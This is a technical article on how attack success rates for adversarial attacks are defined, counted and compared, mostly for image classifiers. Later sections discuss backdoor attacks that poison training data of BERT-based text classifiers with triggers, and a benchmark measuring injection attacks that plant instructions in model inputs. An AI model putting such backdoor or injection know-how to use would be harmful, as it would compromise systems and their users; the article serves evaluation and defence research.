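# Attack success rate as a measure of adversarial attacks: definitions, pitfalls and reporting

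## What is an attack success rate?

An attack success rate is the share of cases in which an adversarial attack makes a machine-learning system do what the attacker wants. It is the usual headline number in research on fooled image classifiers, and researchers have since carried it over to language models that someone talks out of refusing a request. An entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, a collection that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development hosts without endorsing its contents, gives the formula at its barest:

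attack success rate = (number of successful attacks / number of attempted attacks) × 100%

Many papers shorten the name to ASR, which also stands for automatic speech recognition. The rate is simple to calculate, but two papers can define "successful" and "attempted" so differently that their percentages are barely comparable.

### Adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For example, a program that reads handwritten digits takes a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, represented as 784 numbers between 0 (blank) and 1 (full ink), and returns one of the ten digits. Given a picture of a 0, it outputs 0. An attacker wants to alter the picture slightly so that the program outputs 7. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) uses this same case to explain its attack.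 The true class, 0, is called the source class, the class the attacker wants, 7, is called the target class, and the unaltered picture is called the clean input.

The altered picture is an adversarial example, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines as an input that an adversary designs specifically to make a machine-learning system produce a wrong output. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which also showed that designed changes reduce accuracy far more than random noise does. Networks still classified 51% of digit images correctly after random noise had made the images hardly readable to a person, but adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced the accuracy of the networks they targeted to zero.

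### What the attacker may do

An attacker with no limits could rub out the 0 and draw a 7, and the program would then be right to output 7. Papers therefore set a perturbation budget, the largest change to the input that they allow, usually as a bound on a distance between the clean and the altered picture. Two distances dominate:

- The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel.
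- The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels.

Different distance measures can rank the same two changes differently. Shifting all 784 pixels of an image by 0.25 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.25 and an L2 distance of 7. Turning 32 blank pixels fully black gives an L-infinity distance of 1 and an L2 distance of about 5.7. The second change is therefore four times as large as the first by L-infinity distance, but smaller by L2 distance. Both sizes come from experiments on images of digits. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) allowed a shift of up to 0.25 per pixel. The successful attacks of Papernot and colleagues changed 32 pixels on average, with a limit of 14.5% of the pixels.

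The budget is one part of the threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and resources. A white-box attacker knows the model completely, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker cannot see its internals and typically works by submitting inputs and observing outputs. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) distinguishes three black-box threat models: a cap on the number of queries, partial information about the model's scores, and access to the output label alone. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers, complain that papers often leave the attacker's knowledge ill-defined, which makes their results hard to reproduce or compare.

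In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the altered picture on one model, the surrogate, and tries it on another, the target. The success rate can differ greatly between the two, so the surrogate's rate does not measure the danger to the target. Szegedy and colleagues computed adversarial digits on a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units, and that network misclassified all of them. A similar network with 200 units per layer misclassified 6.6% of the same images, and a network of a different design misclassified 2%. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) uses "success rate" for the share of altered images that fool the surrogate and "transferability" for the share that fool the target.

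### From attacks to a percentage

An attack success rate is meaningful only when its definition states which cases to count, what makes a case a success, what the attacker may do, and how to combine several attempts at one case into a single result.

An attack success rate depends on what the attacker is allowed to do, and even a small restriction can change it. Papernot and colleagues let their attack change up to 14.5% of an image's pixels. It reached the target class in 97.1% of cases when it added ink to the digits, and in 64.7% when it could only remove ink.

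Whether an attack succeeds depends on its goal. Suppose the attacker wants to turn the 0 into a 7 and the program outputs 6. This is a success for an untargeted attack, which needs only a wrong output, but a failure for a targeted attack, which needs the output the attacker chose. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* uses the targeted rule and counts every other wrong class as a failure. Sometimes only one direction of error matters. Carlini and colleagues point out that a defender against malware may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign. Another goal, one of four in the taxonomy of Papernot and colleagues, is confidence reduction, where the attacker only wants the program to be less sure that the 0 is a 0. An ordinary attack success rate doesn't count this as a success if the label stays the same.

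The cases may be images, or pairs of an image and a target class. Papernot and colleagues attacked each of 10,000 digit images towards all nine wrong classes, which gives 90,000 cases, so a single image can account for nine failures. The 2018 black-box experiments instead used 1,000 random images, with one random target for each (100 images where the attacker saw only labels). Papers also differ on whether they count images that the program misclassified before the attack.

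The rate also depends on how we count multiple tries on the same picture. Suppose the attack on our 0 reaches six of the nine wrong digits. The rate for this picture is 67% if we count each pair of picture and target digit, 100% if one hit is enough (any-of-K success, where K is the number of tries), and 0% if every try must hit (all-of-K success). Published results vary just as widely. *EAD* (2017), a paper on a family of image attacks, reports best, average and worst cases over target classes, and the rates for one attack on one dataset are 99.9%, 39% and 0%.

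Repeating the same attack has a similar effect. In an appendix, Goodfellow and colleagues start from random noise and take a single step towards a chosen class. For "airplane", the hardest of their ten classes, one try succeeds 24.7% of the time. An attacker who draws fresh noise for each of ten tries will succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 0.247)^10, or about 94%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the first will think the attack is much harder than a reader who sees only the second.

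### Error rate, fooling rate, success rate

The metric went through several names. Szegedy and colleagues used "error" for the proportion of misclassified instances. Their method always worked on the model under attack, so the size of the change it needed was more informative. Goodfellow and colleagues reported an "error rate" on adversarial examples of 99.9% for a simple digit classifier and 89.4% for a deeper one. In their 2015 paper, Papernot and colleagues formally defined "success rate" as the percentage of adversarial samples that the network assigns to the target class. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reported in its abstract a "misclassification rate" of 96.19% on a commercial classifier from Amazon and 88.94% on one from Google.

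The term "fooling rate" comes from work on a different kind of attack. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) looked for one fixed pattern that fools a network when added to almost any image, and reported the proportion of images whose label changes. By 2017, the tables in *EAD* used the abbreviation, with the note "ASR means attack success rate (%)". The older names are still used. For example, *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) reports a fooling rate of 69.1% for a simulated white-box attack on a classifier of radar images.

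These names refer to different counts. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compare the model's output under attack with its output on the clean image, without using the true class. An error rate compares the output under attack with the true class, even if the model was already wrong on the clean image. The table shows how each measure treats a picture of a 0 that an attacker wants the model to read as 7.

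| Output on the clean picture | Output under attack | Error rate | Fooling rate | Targeted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | success | success | success |
| 0 | 6 | success | success | failure |
| 6 | 6 | success | failure | failure |
| 6 | 0 | failure | success | failure |
| 7 | 7 | success | failure | success |

In the fourth row, the attack corrected a mistake, but the fooling rate still counts it as a success. In the last row, the attack changed nothing, yet two of the three measures count it as a success. *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (Zhao and Stamm, 2021), a study of stickers on road signs, gives separate formulas for untargeted and targeted attack success rate, which behave like the error-rate and targeted columns. So even the modern term "attack success rate" does not specify which measure is meant. Counting only pictures that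 the program classified correctly before the attack would remove the last three rows.

### Three claims on one figure

Researchers who propose attacks use the rate to show that theirs beat earlier ones. This is the least demanding use because it only requires testing the attacks with the same model, images, budget and rule for success. The attack with the higher rate is then better under those conditions, whether or not they are realistic.

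Researchers who propose defences want a low attack success rate. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples as well as clean ones, and its error rate under their one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. This is good evidence about that one attack but weaker evidence about the defence. Carlini and colleagues note that the method was meant to demonstrate a point about the linearity of neural networks, that it was never a strong test of robustness, and that many defences stop it almost perfectly. A ranking of models can also reverse with the choice of distance. With an L2 budget, the universal patterns of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fooled the VGG-16 network on 90.3% of validation images and VGG-F on 87.0%. With an L-infinity budget, the figures were 78.3% and 93.7%.

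The third use is to judge whether a system is safe, which is much harder to support with an attack success rate. A high rate establishes a weakness within the stated threat model, but a low rate establishes only that most of the attempted attacks failed, and a claim of safety also covers attacks nobody has tried yet. The OECD catalogue entry therefore goes too far when it says that monitoring and minimising the rate "ensures the safe and trustworthy deployment of AI systems". Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack gets through. They calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure in a system that fails one time in a billion, so random testing is a poor substitute for a determined adversary.

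### The standard error

An attack success rate is also an estimate from a sample, and another sample of images would have given a somewhat different figure. If a researcher draws n cases at random and independently, and a share p of them are successes, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.5 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 0.0158, or 1.6 percentage points. Roughly 95% of samples land within two standard errors of the true rate, so a measured 50% is compatible with a true rate of about 47% to 53%. With 100 cases and the same p, the standard error is 5 points. It shrinks as the rate approaches 0 or 1, and is about half a point at a rate of 97% with 1,000 cases.

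The formula accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that the cases are independent, but nine attacks on the same picture of a 0 are not. A larger sample does not correct for a weak attack or a loose definition of success.

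## Which inputs should be counted?

If a classifier misclassifies a clean picture of a 0 as a 6, counting that picture as a success credits an untargeted attack with an error that the model made without it. Many papers therefore use the conditional success rate, which is computed only over inputs that the model classified correctly when clean.

### The conditional success rate

Let a test set contain N inputs. The model classifies C of them correctly when they are clean, and the attack turns F of those C correct answers into wrong ones. Then

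conditional success rate = F / C

*SoundBreak* (2026) studies attacks on the audio input of models that also take video and a written question. It gives the usual reason for counting only inputs the model answers correctly without the attack: the model's baseline errors would otherwise inflate the rate.

The conditional success rate has a simple relation to robust accuracy, which is the share of all test inputs that the model classifies correctly both clean and under attack. Of the C correct answers, C − F survive the attack, so robust accuracy is (C − F)/N. Clean accuracy is C/N. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy gives (C − F)/C, which is 1 − F/C, and therefore

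conditional success rate = 1 − (robust accuracy / clean accuracy)

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, write the same identity as a product, with accuracy under attack equal to clean accuracy times one minus the success rate. A model with 80% clean accuracy and a 75% conditional success rate has a robust accuracy of 0.80 × 0.25, or 20%.

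The identity holds only for untargeted attacks, because a targeted attack that produces some other wrong class lowers robust accuracy without counting as a success. The identity also fails if we replace robust accuracy with plain accuracy on the attacked inputs, because an attack sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoid this problem by attacking only the inputs that the model classified correctly.

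In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image classifiers. For some attacks they had only the altered images, so they estimated the success rate from the accuracy on those images and the accuracy on a similar set of clean images. To check the estimate, they applied it to 19 attacks for which they had both the original and altered images. It was 3.09 percentage points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 1.93 points over the 684 combinations of model and attack. The shortfall equals the number of images that went from wrong to right, divided by C, the number classified correctly before the attack. At a clean accuracy of 80%, a shortfall of 3.09 points would mean that about 25 images in every 1,000 were corrected in this way. Zimmerli and colleagues found that the estimate still ranked the models consistently,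 so it can be used to compare models within one study, but it shouldn't be compared with a rate that someone else measured directly.

The condition also needs a definition of "correct", which is less obvious when the output is a number. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for models that make choices and give scores, treats a score as correct if it is within 0.5 of the reference value. It also drops inputs for which the attacked model returns no valid response. This second filter operates after the attack, so it can hide part of the attack's effect. Suppose the model answers 800 inputs correctly before an attack, and the attack flips 500 of those answers, leaves 200 intact and causes invalid responses for the other 100. The rate is 71% if we drop the invalid responses, 75% if we count them as successes and 62.5% if we count them as failures.

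Inputs may also carry unequal weight. *DecisionRobust* tries several altered versions of each input and reports both an any-of-K rate per input and a rate per version. If one input has a single version that fails and another has nine versions that all succeed, the rate per input is 50% and the rate per version is 90%, because the second input counts nine times in the rate per version.

### Four rates from one experiment

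Suppose a classifier, model A, correctly classifies 800 of the 1,000 clean images in a test set. An untargeted attack on the model has the following effects.

| Clean output | Output under attack | Images |
|---|---|---|
| correct | wrong | 600 |
| correct | correct | 200 |
| wrong | correct | 10 |
| wrong | a different wrong class | 90 |
| wrong | the same wrong class | 100 |

We can calculate four percentages from these counts, and papers have called most of them "attack success rate" or "fooling rate".

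| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional success rate | 600 / 800 | 75% |
| Flips over all images | 600 / 1,000 | 60% |
| Error after attack | (600 + 90 + 100) / 1,000 | 79% |
| Any label change | (600 + 10 + 90) / 1,000 | 70% |

A researcher who wants to know how often the attack breaks a correct answer needs the 75%. An operator deciding whether to run model A where attackers are active cares how many answers will be wrong, whatever the cause, and needs the 79%. The 60% is the accuracy lost to the attack (80% clean accuracy minus 20% robust accuracy). The 70% describes how unstable the outputs are. It doesn't use the true classes, so researchers can measure it on unlabelled images.

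All four measures count the same 600 flips. They differ only in how they treat the 200 images that model A misclassified when clean, so any two differ by at most the clean error rate, which is 20 points here. For a very accurate model, the choice hardly matters. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues similarly argue that three theoretical definitions of an adversarial example nearly coincide when the model is accurate and the changes to the input are small. The first definition compares the output under attack with the clean output, the second with the true class of the clean input, and the third with the true class of the altered input.

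The choice matters much more for less accurate models. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) defines its untargeted success rate as the error after attack over all samples, as Zhao and Stamm do for road signs, and applies it to transfer attacks. If the target model misclassifies 30% of clean inputs and the transferred attack changes none of its outputs, the transfer success rate is still 30%. The paper also divides the transfer rate by the target's white-box rate, to allow for targets that resist attacks in general. With a white-box rate of 90%, the result would be 0.33, even though nothing had transferred. Readers can notice this only because the paper also reports clean accuracy.

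Restricting the denominator but not the numerator is worse. *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025) studies groups of language-model agents that vote on answers to maths problems. Its text defines the success rate as the fraction of originally correct answers that become incorrect when noise is added to the question, but its formula divides all wrong answers after the attack by the number of originally correct ones. For model A, the formula gives 790/800, or 99%, while the written definition gives 75%. For a less accurate model, the formula can exceed 100%, although the paper states that the rate lies between 0 and 1. The mismatch may be only a notation error, but anyone who implements the formula as printed will get a different rate from the one the text defines.

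### Two models in opposite order

Now add model B, which classifies only 600 of the same 1,000 images correctly when they are clean. The attack flips 420 of them.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Conditional success rate | 75% | 70% |
| Robust accuracy | 20% | 18% |

Model B is more robust than model A by conditional success rate but less robust by robust accuracy. Both figures are correct. Model B keeps a larger share of its correct answers under attack, but it had fewer to begin with and ends up with fewer than model A. With a conditional success rate of 70%, model B would need a clean accuracy of two thirds to match model A's robust accuracy.

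A low conditional success rate can't prove that a defence is good. For example, a program that outputs 0 for every picture of a digit is right on a tenth of the pictures if the ten digits are equally common, and no attack can change its answers. Its conditional success rate is 0%, the best possible, but its robust accuracy is only 10%.

Researchers who test defences face milder versions of this problem, because a defence may reduce clean accuracy. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026) deals with attackers who alter a model's stored parameters instead of its inputs. It computes the success rate over the inputs that each defended model classifies correctly, so that defences with different clean accuracies can be compared. This stops a model's ordinary errors from inflating its rate. But a defence that loses accuracy on difficult inputs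 does not raise its success rate by doing so, and may even lower it, because those inputs are no longer counted. The paper also reports clean accuracy, so readers can calculate robust accuracy by multiplying clean accuracy by one minus the success rate.

The reverse mistake is to treat robust accuracy as a measure of resistance to attack. Model A has higher robust accuracy only because it was more accurate before the attack. The 75% and 70% figures better indicate which model's correct answers are harder to overturn, although they are based on different sets of images.

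### One name, several definitions

Many researchers take their metrics from software toolkits, but the toolkits define accuracy under attack over different inputs. The *Evaluation* page of advsecurenet's documentation defines "adversarial accuracy" as the number of correctly classified adversarial images divided by the total number of samples. Holistic AI's *Metrics* uses the same term for the share of initially correct samples that remain correct. The *Glossary* of HEART, an extension of the widely used Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, also restricts "adversarial accuracy" to initially correct samples, and reserves "robust accuracy" for all samples. Another entry in the same glossary defines robust accuracy as accuracy on adversarial examples, without stating which inputs they came from.

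Applied to model A, these definitions give three different results.

| Source | Term | Calculation | Model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| advsecurenet | adversarial accuracy | (200 + 10) / 1,000 | 21% |
| HEART | robust accuracy | (200 + 10) / 1,000 | 21% |
| Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues | adversarial accuracy | 200 / 1,000 | 20% |
| HEART, Holistic AI | adversarial accuracy | 200 / 800 | 25% |

Subtracting "adversarial accuracy" from 100% gives the conditional attack success rate, 75%, under the definition used by HEART and Holistic AI, but gives the error after attack, 79%, under advsecurenet's definition. The advsecurenet page defines "attack success rate" over only the inputs that the model initially classified correctly, so the page's two metrics have different denominators. In its worked example, a model classifies 950 of 1,000 images correctly before the attack and 700 after it. The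 subtraction gives 30%, while the conditional success rate is 250/950, or 26%, if no wrong answer became right.

For transfer attacks, the same toolkit uses a different denominator, the number of adversarial examples that fooled the surrogate. In its example, 80 of 100 fool the surrogate and 50 of those 80 also fool a second model, so the transferability rate is 62.5%. Dividing by all 100 would give 50%, or more if some of the 20 failures fooled the second model. The definition also doesn't require the second model to have classified the clean input correctly, so its ordinary mistakes can count as successful transfers.

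Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues originally defined the fooling rate so that any change in the predicted label counts, even if the model had already misclassified the clean image. The true class appears neither in the condition they set for their universal pattern nor in their algorithm's stopping rule. However, they also describe the altered images as "misclassified", which may have encouraged later readers to assume that only images the model first classified correctly should count.

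Lemeire and colleagues cite the universal-perturbation paper for the term "fooling rate" and treat fooling rate, attack success rate and error rate as names for one measure. But their formula counts only images that the model classified correctly when clean. For model A, the original definition gives 70% and theirs gives 75%. In their experiments the difference is negligible and can be at most about 1.2 points, because their five radar-image classifiers have clean accuracies between 98.8% and 99.7%. The ImageNet classifiers in the original paper made many more mistakes on clean images, so the definitions could have given clearly different results there.

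### Several models on the same images

The conditional rates of models A and B are also hard to compare because they are computed over different sets of images. Suppose both models classify 500 images correctly, model A alone classifies another 300 correctly, model B alone another 100, and neither gets the last 100 right. The flips might then be distributed as follows.

| Images | Flipped for model A | Flipped for model B |
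|---|---|---|
| Both models correct (500) | 330 (66%) | 340 (68%) |
| Only model A correct (300) | 270 (90%) | not counted |
| Only model B correct (100) | not counted | 80 (80%) |
| All initially correct images | 600 of 800 (75%) | 420 of 600 (70%) |

On the 500 shared images, model A is slightly harder to fool. Its overall attack success rate is higher because it also counts 300 images that model B misclassified even without an attack. Model A classified these correctly, but only narrowly, and the attack succeeded on most of them. The conditional success rate can therefore penalise a model for classifying difficult images correctly.

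Attack success rates can cover different inputs even within a single system. In *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving*, each group size from 1 to 25 agents has its own set of problems that it solved correctly before the attack. If larger groups solve more of the hard problems, their attack success rates are measured on a harder set, which may explain part of any difference between group sizes.

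One remedy is to keep only the images that every model in the comparison classifies correctly. All rates then refer to the same images, and every model has 100% clean accuracy on them, so the four measures from the earlier example give the same value. The conditional success rate also equals one minus robust accuracy, so the two can no longer lead to opposite rankings of the models.

Filtering out every image that any of the models misclassifies makes the test set smaller and easier. Two models with clean accuracies of 80% and 60% are both right on between 40% and 60% of the images. With ten models that are each right 80% of the time, the shared set is 80% of the images if all ten fail on the same ones, but only 0.8^10, or 11%, if their failures are independent. Real models probably fall in between, because some images are difficult for nearly all of them. The filter removes those images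 and keeps the ones that even the weakest model classifies correctly, which the stronger models often classify with high confidence. In the example, the filter lowers both success rates, from 75% to 66% for model A and from 70% to 68% for model B.

The filter also makes each model's rate depend on the other models in the study. If a researcher adds one weak classifier, the shared set shrinks and the other models' rates change, even though those models and the attack are unchanged. Two papers using the filter can therefore report different rates for the same model, attack and dataset. The filter is suited to ranking models within one comparison, but robust accuracy over the whole test set is better for estimating how a model would perform on the full range of inputs.

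### Inputs that already belong to the target class

The success rate of a targeted attack must exclude inputs whose true class is the target class, even if the model classifies them correctly. For example, if the attacker wants every digit to be classified as 7, a correctly classified 7 already meets that goal without an attack, so counting it as a success would inflate the rate.

The size of the error depends on how common the target class is. Let a share q of the test inputs belong to it, let the model output the target for a share r of those, and let the attack succeed on a share s of the rest. Without the exclusion, the measured rate is

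(1 − q) × s + q × r

If the true success rate is 50% and r = 95%, the measured rate is 54.5% with ten equally common classes and 72.5% with two, such as positive and negative reviews. With 1,000 equally common classes, the error is too small to notice.

Targeted attacks should be tested on inputs that are outside the target class and that the model classifies correctly before the attack. Otherwise, when the target is 7, a picture of a 1 that the model already mistakes for a 7 could count as a success. *DecisionRobust* tests injection attacks, which plant instructions in the input, and computes two rates over the same set of initially correct inputs. Its "flip" rate counts any wrong decision, and its "target" rate counts only the decision that the attacker chose. Because the denominators match, the flip rate minus the target rate is the share of correct decisions that went wrong in a way the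 attacker did not intend, as long as the target is a wrong answer.

The exclusion matters most for backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a particular word, and then outputs the target class. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) defines the success rate as the share of triggered inputs from all other classes that the model assigns to the target class. This still counts inputs that the model would have mistaken for the target class without the trigger. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, uses a stricter definition for classification tasks, counting only inputs that the model originally classifies correctly as a class other than the target.

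### How much the backdoor adds

Even the strict count can overstate a backdoor's effect, because inserting the trigger changes the input, and that change alone may cause a misclassification. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested for this in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*. They trained two copies of each text classifier, one on clean data and one on partly poisoned data, and gave both the same triggered test sentences. The clean copy was not trained on the trigger, so when it assigns a sentence to the target class, either it has made an ordinary error or the sentence's meaning has changed. Their corrected measure, the success rate difference, is the poisoned copy's success rate minus the clean copy's.

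The correction matters little for an attack that inserts a fixed trigger but a great deal for attacks that rewrite the whole sentence. The results below are for classifiers built on BERT, a language model. SST-2 is a dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The last column divides the difference by its largest possible value, given the clean model's rate.

| Trigger and dataset | Clean model | Poisoned model | Difference | Share of possible difference |
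|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted trigger, SST-2 | 8.92% | 100% | 91.08 points | 100% |
| Unusual syntax, SST-2 | 25.46% | 98.18% | 72.72 points | 98% |
| Biblical style, SST-2 | 79.98% | 94.70% | 14.72 points | 74% |
| Poetic style, hate speech | 88.55% | 90.04% | 1.49 points | 13% |

All four attacks succeed at least 90% of the time by the usual measure, but the success rate difference for the poetic style is close to zero on the hate-speech data, because a model without a backdoor makes the same "errors" on nearly as many sentences. Shen and colleagues give two reasons for these errors. Rewriting produces sentences unlike those in the training data (a detector flagged 21.1% of the poetic SST-2 sentences as such), and it can also change a sentence's meaning so that the target label becomes correct.

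Shen and colleagues conclude that the syntactic attack is a much stronger backdoor than the stylistic one. The difference in success rate between the poisoned and clean models only partly supports this, because it can be small either when the backdoor is weak or when the clean model already assigns most of the rewritten sentences to the target class. With the biblical style on SST-2, the backdoor adds only 14.72 points out of a possible 20.02. If the poisoned model also assigns to the target class every sentence that the clean model does, the backdoor worked on about 74% of the sentences whose label it could change. The same calculation gives 13% for the hate-speech data, so that backdoor looks weak by either measure. It would also be better to keep the sign of the difference, because the published formula takes the absolute value and would therefore count a trigger that made the target class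 less likely as attack strength.

The 2026 survey uses another baseline, the share of clean inputs on which the backdoored model produces the target behaviour. This shows whether the backdoor fires without its trigger, but it would not have exposed the problem that Shen and colleagues found, because a model can classify unaltered sentences perfectly and still fail on biblical paraphrases, with or without a backdoor. To tell whether the backdoor or the paraphrasing caused the errors, a researcher has to test the same paraphrases on a model without the backdoor, which means training a second model.

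For ordinary adversarial attacks, an easier version of the same check is to replace the designed change with a random one of the same size. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did this on one network, CaffeNet, their universal pattern changed the label of 85% of images, while random patterns of equal L2 size changed 10%. Lemeire and colleagues tested an attack that places metal reflectors around a vehicle to mislead a radar-image classifier. Optimised placements fooled the classifier 69.1% of the time, compared with 7.4% for random ones. In both experiments, most of the effect came from the design of the attack. A conditional success rate can't show this without the random baseline, because it also counts images that are classified correctly when clean but that almost any disturbance would flip.

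## How much does the rate depend on the source image and the classes?

Two researchers can attack the same model with the same method, count only images that it classifies correctly when clean, and still report different attack success rates because one picked easier images or easier target classes. Researchers who use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, usually have to choose images because they attack only a sample, often of 1,000 images, to save computing time.

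### Fragile images

*Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku et al., 2021) measured how much the choice of source image matters. The study used the 19,025 ImageNet validation images that seven models all classify correctly before any attack. Five of the models are convolutional networks (AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) and two are vision transformers (ViT-B and ViT-L). Each model served as the surrogate for attacks on the other six, giving 42 surrogate-target pairs.

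They ran three attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps towards a wrong class and pulls the image back inside the perturbation budget after each one. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest L2 change that works. MI-FGSM repeats the fast gradient sign method and carries momentum over from earlier steps. The budget let each pixel change by at most 38 on a scale of 0 to 255.

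In total, 825,005 adversarial examples transferred: 173,542 from PGD, 115,688 from Carlini–Wagner and 535,775 from MI-FGSM. With 19,025 images and 42 model pairs, each attack had 799,050 chances, so the transfer rates were about 22%, 14% and 67%. Ozbulak and colleagues checked the other six models at every step of an attack, and if the attack failed they tried again with a new target class, up to five times. These are therefore any-of-K rates, and an attacker who could submit only one finished image would succeed less often.

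To test whether some images are easier to attack than others, Ozbulak and colleagues then distorted the same images without any attack. They used two kinds of random noise and a uniform shift of all pixels, within the same limit of 38. At least one model's predicted label changed for 9,615 images, about half, which they call fragile. A stricter rule would give a smaller proportion, since one changed label across seven models, three distortions and repeated tries was enough to count. The split is still informative because the distortions were not designed to fool any model. Adversarial examples made from the fragile images transferred far more often than those made from the other 9,410, with the same attacks, models and budget.

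Individual images differ greatly in how often they transfer. Averaged over the three attacks, 585 images transferred in fewer than five of the 42 pairs, while 1,743 transferred in more than 25.

Sorting images by attacking all of them is expensive, so Ozbulak and colleagues looked for a predictor that needs only the clean image. The one they preferred is a ratio:

Q = (second-highest class probability) / (highest class probability)

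If a model gives a photograph a probability of 0.50 for its true class and 0.40 for the runner-up, Q is 0.8, and a small perturbation may be enough to swap the two. If the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.01, Q is about 0.01. The correlation between Q and the number of pairs in which an image transferred was 0.58 for PGD, 0.57 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.42 for MI-FGSM. A simpler measure, one minus the highest probability, did about as well (0.61, 0.57 and 0.43).

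These correlations are moderate, but transfer rates differ widely between the images with the lowest and highest Q. The table gives the rates for PGD, with the images sorted by Q.

| Surrogate and target model | Lowest tenth by Q | All images | Highest tenth by Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L to AlexNet | 1.7% | 34.2% | 88.2% |
| AlexNet to SqueezeNet | 5.6% | 47.8% | 94.0% |
| DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 | 5.4% | 33.6% | 75.4% |
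| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 5.4% | 27.7% | 73.2% |
| ViT-L to ViT-B | 52.6% | 67.2% | 86.0% |
| ViT-B to ViT-L | 27.5% | 44.7% | 72.8% |

The choice of images can reverse a comparison between models. On the lowest tenth, PGD transfers to ViT-B about nine times as often as to SqueezeNet, but on the highest tenth it transfers to SqueezeNet more often. The gap between attacks also depends on the images. From ViT-L to AlexNet, MI-FGSM beats PGD by 79 percentage points on the lowest tenth (80.6% against 1.7%) and by 11 on the highest (98.9% against 88.2%). Testing on confident images can therefore make a new attack look much stronger than PGD, while testing on doubtful ones can make the difference look small.

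### Is a range of 12.5 points more than chance?

Ozbulak and colleagues also drew 1,000 of the 19,025 images at random, repeated this 10,000 times, and compared the draws with the lowest and highest transfer rates. These rates differed by up to 12.5 percentage points. This matches the gap for PGD attacks transferred from ViT-B to ViT-L, where the lowest rate was 38.7% and the highest 51.2%. They conclude that even random sampling can produce conflicting results, depending on the images selected.

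They do not compare this range with what chance alone would produce, but the calculation is short. The transfer rate over all images is 44.7%, so the standard error for a draw of 1,000 is

√(0.447 × 0.553 / 1,000) × √(18,025 / 19,024) ≈ 1.53 points

The second factor, about 0.97, corrects for the limited pool, since no draw can contain the same image twice. The lowest and highest of 10,000 values from a normal distribution are on average about 7.7 standard deviations apart, so we would expect a range of 7.7 × 1.53, or 11.8 points, from chance alone, close to the observed 12.5. The range is wide mainly because it is the gap between the two most extreme of 10,000 draws. Two draws picked at random would differ by only about 1.7 points on average.

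The evidence that images differ in fragility is the split into fragile and other images, together with the steep rise of the transfer rate with Q. The range across draws could not have shown this. For a given attack and pair of models, each image either transfers or doesn't, so the range depends on the share of images that transfer, the size of the draw and the size of the pool. It would be the same if all images were equally fragile and chance determined which ones transferred.

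The paper's supplement gives ranges for 21 combinations of attack and model pair. They average 10.3 points, close to the 9.6 predicted by the same calculation, but individual ranges match their predictions less closely. The widest is 13.6 points, for PGD from AlexNet to SqueezeNet, where 11.8 would be expected by chance. The range for Carlini–Wagner from ViT-L to AlexNet is 12.1 points against a predicted 7.8, and for MI-FGSM from DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 it is 5.0 against 7.0. Simple random draws should rarely produce differences this large in either direction, and the paper's description of the sampling doesn't explain them.

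As a remedy, Ozbulak and colleagues suggest dropping images from both ends of the scale before sampling. When they dropped the quarter with the lowest Q and the quarter with the highest, the range between ViT-B and ViT-L fell from 12.5 to 7.6 points. The smaller pool explains only a little of this drop. With 9,511 images left instead of 19,025, draws of 1,000 overlap more and so differ less, but this lowers the predicted range only from 11.8 to 11.4 points. The rest is hard to explain, because the transfer rate among the remaining images is 42.0%, close to what it was before, and at that rate random draws should still range over about 11.4 points, however alike the images are. The drop to 7.6 points is therefore weak support for the filter.

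Filtering also changes what the rate measures, because it removes the hardest and easiest images to attack. A better use of Q is to keep all the images and draw a fixed share from each band of Q, so that no sample contains too many fragile images by chance. For PGD from ViT-L to AlexNet, using the five bands that the supplement's figures allow would cut the standard error from about 1.5 to 1.3 percentage points, a modest gain that is about the same as from drawing 1,400 images instead of 1,000.

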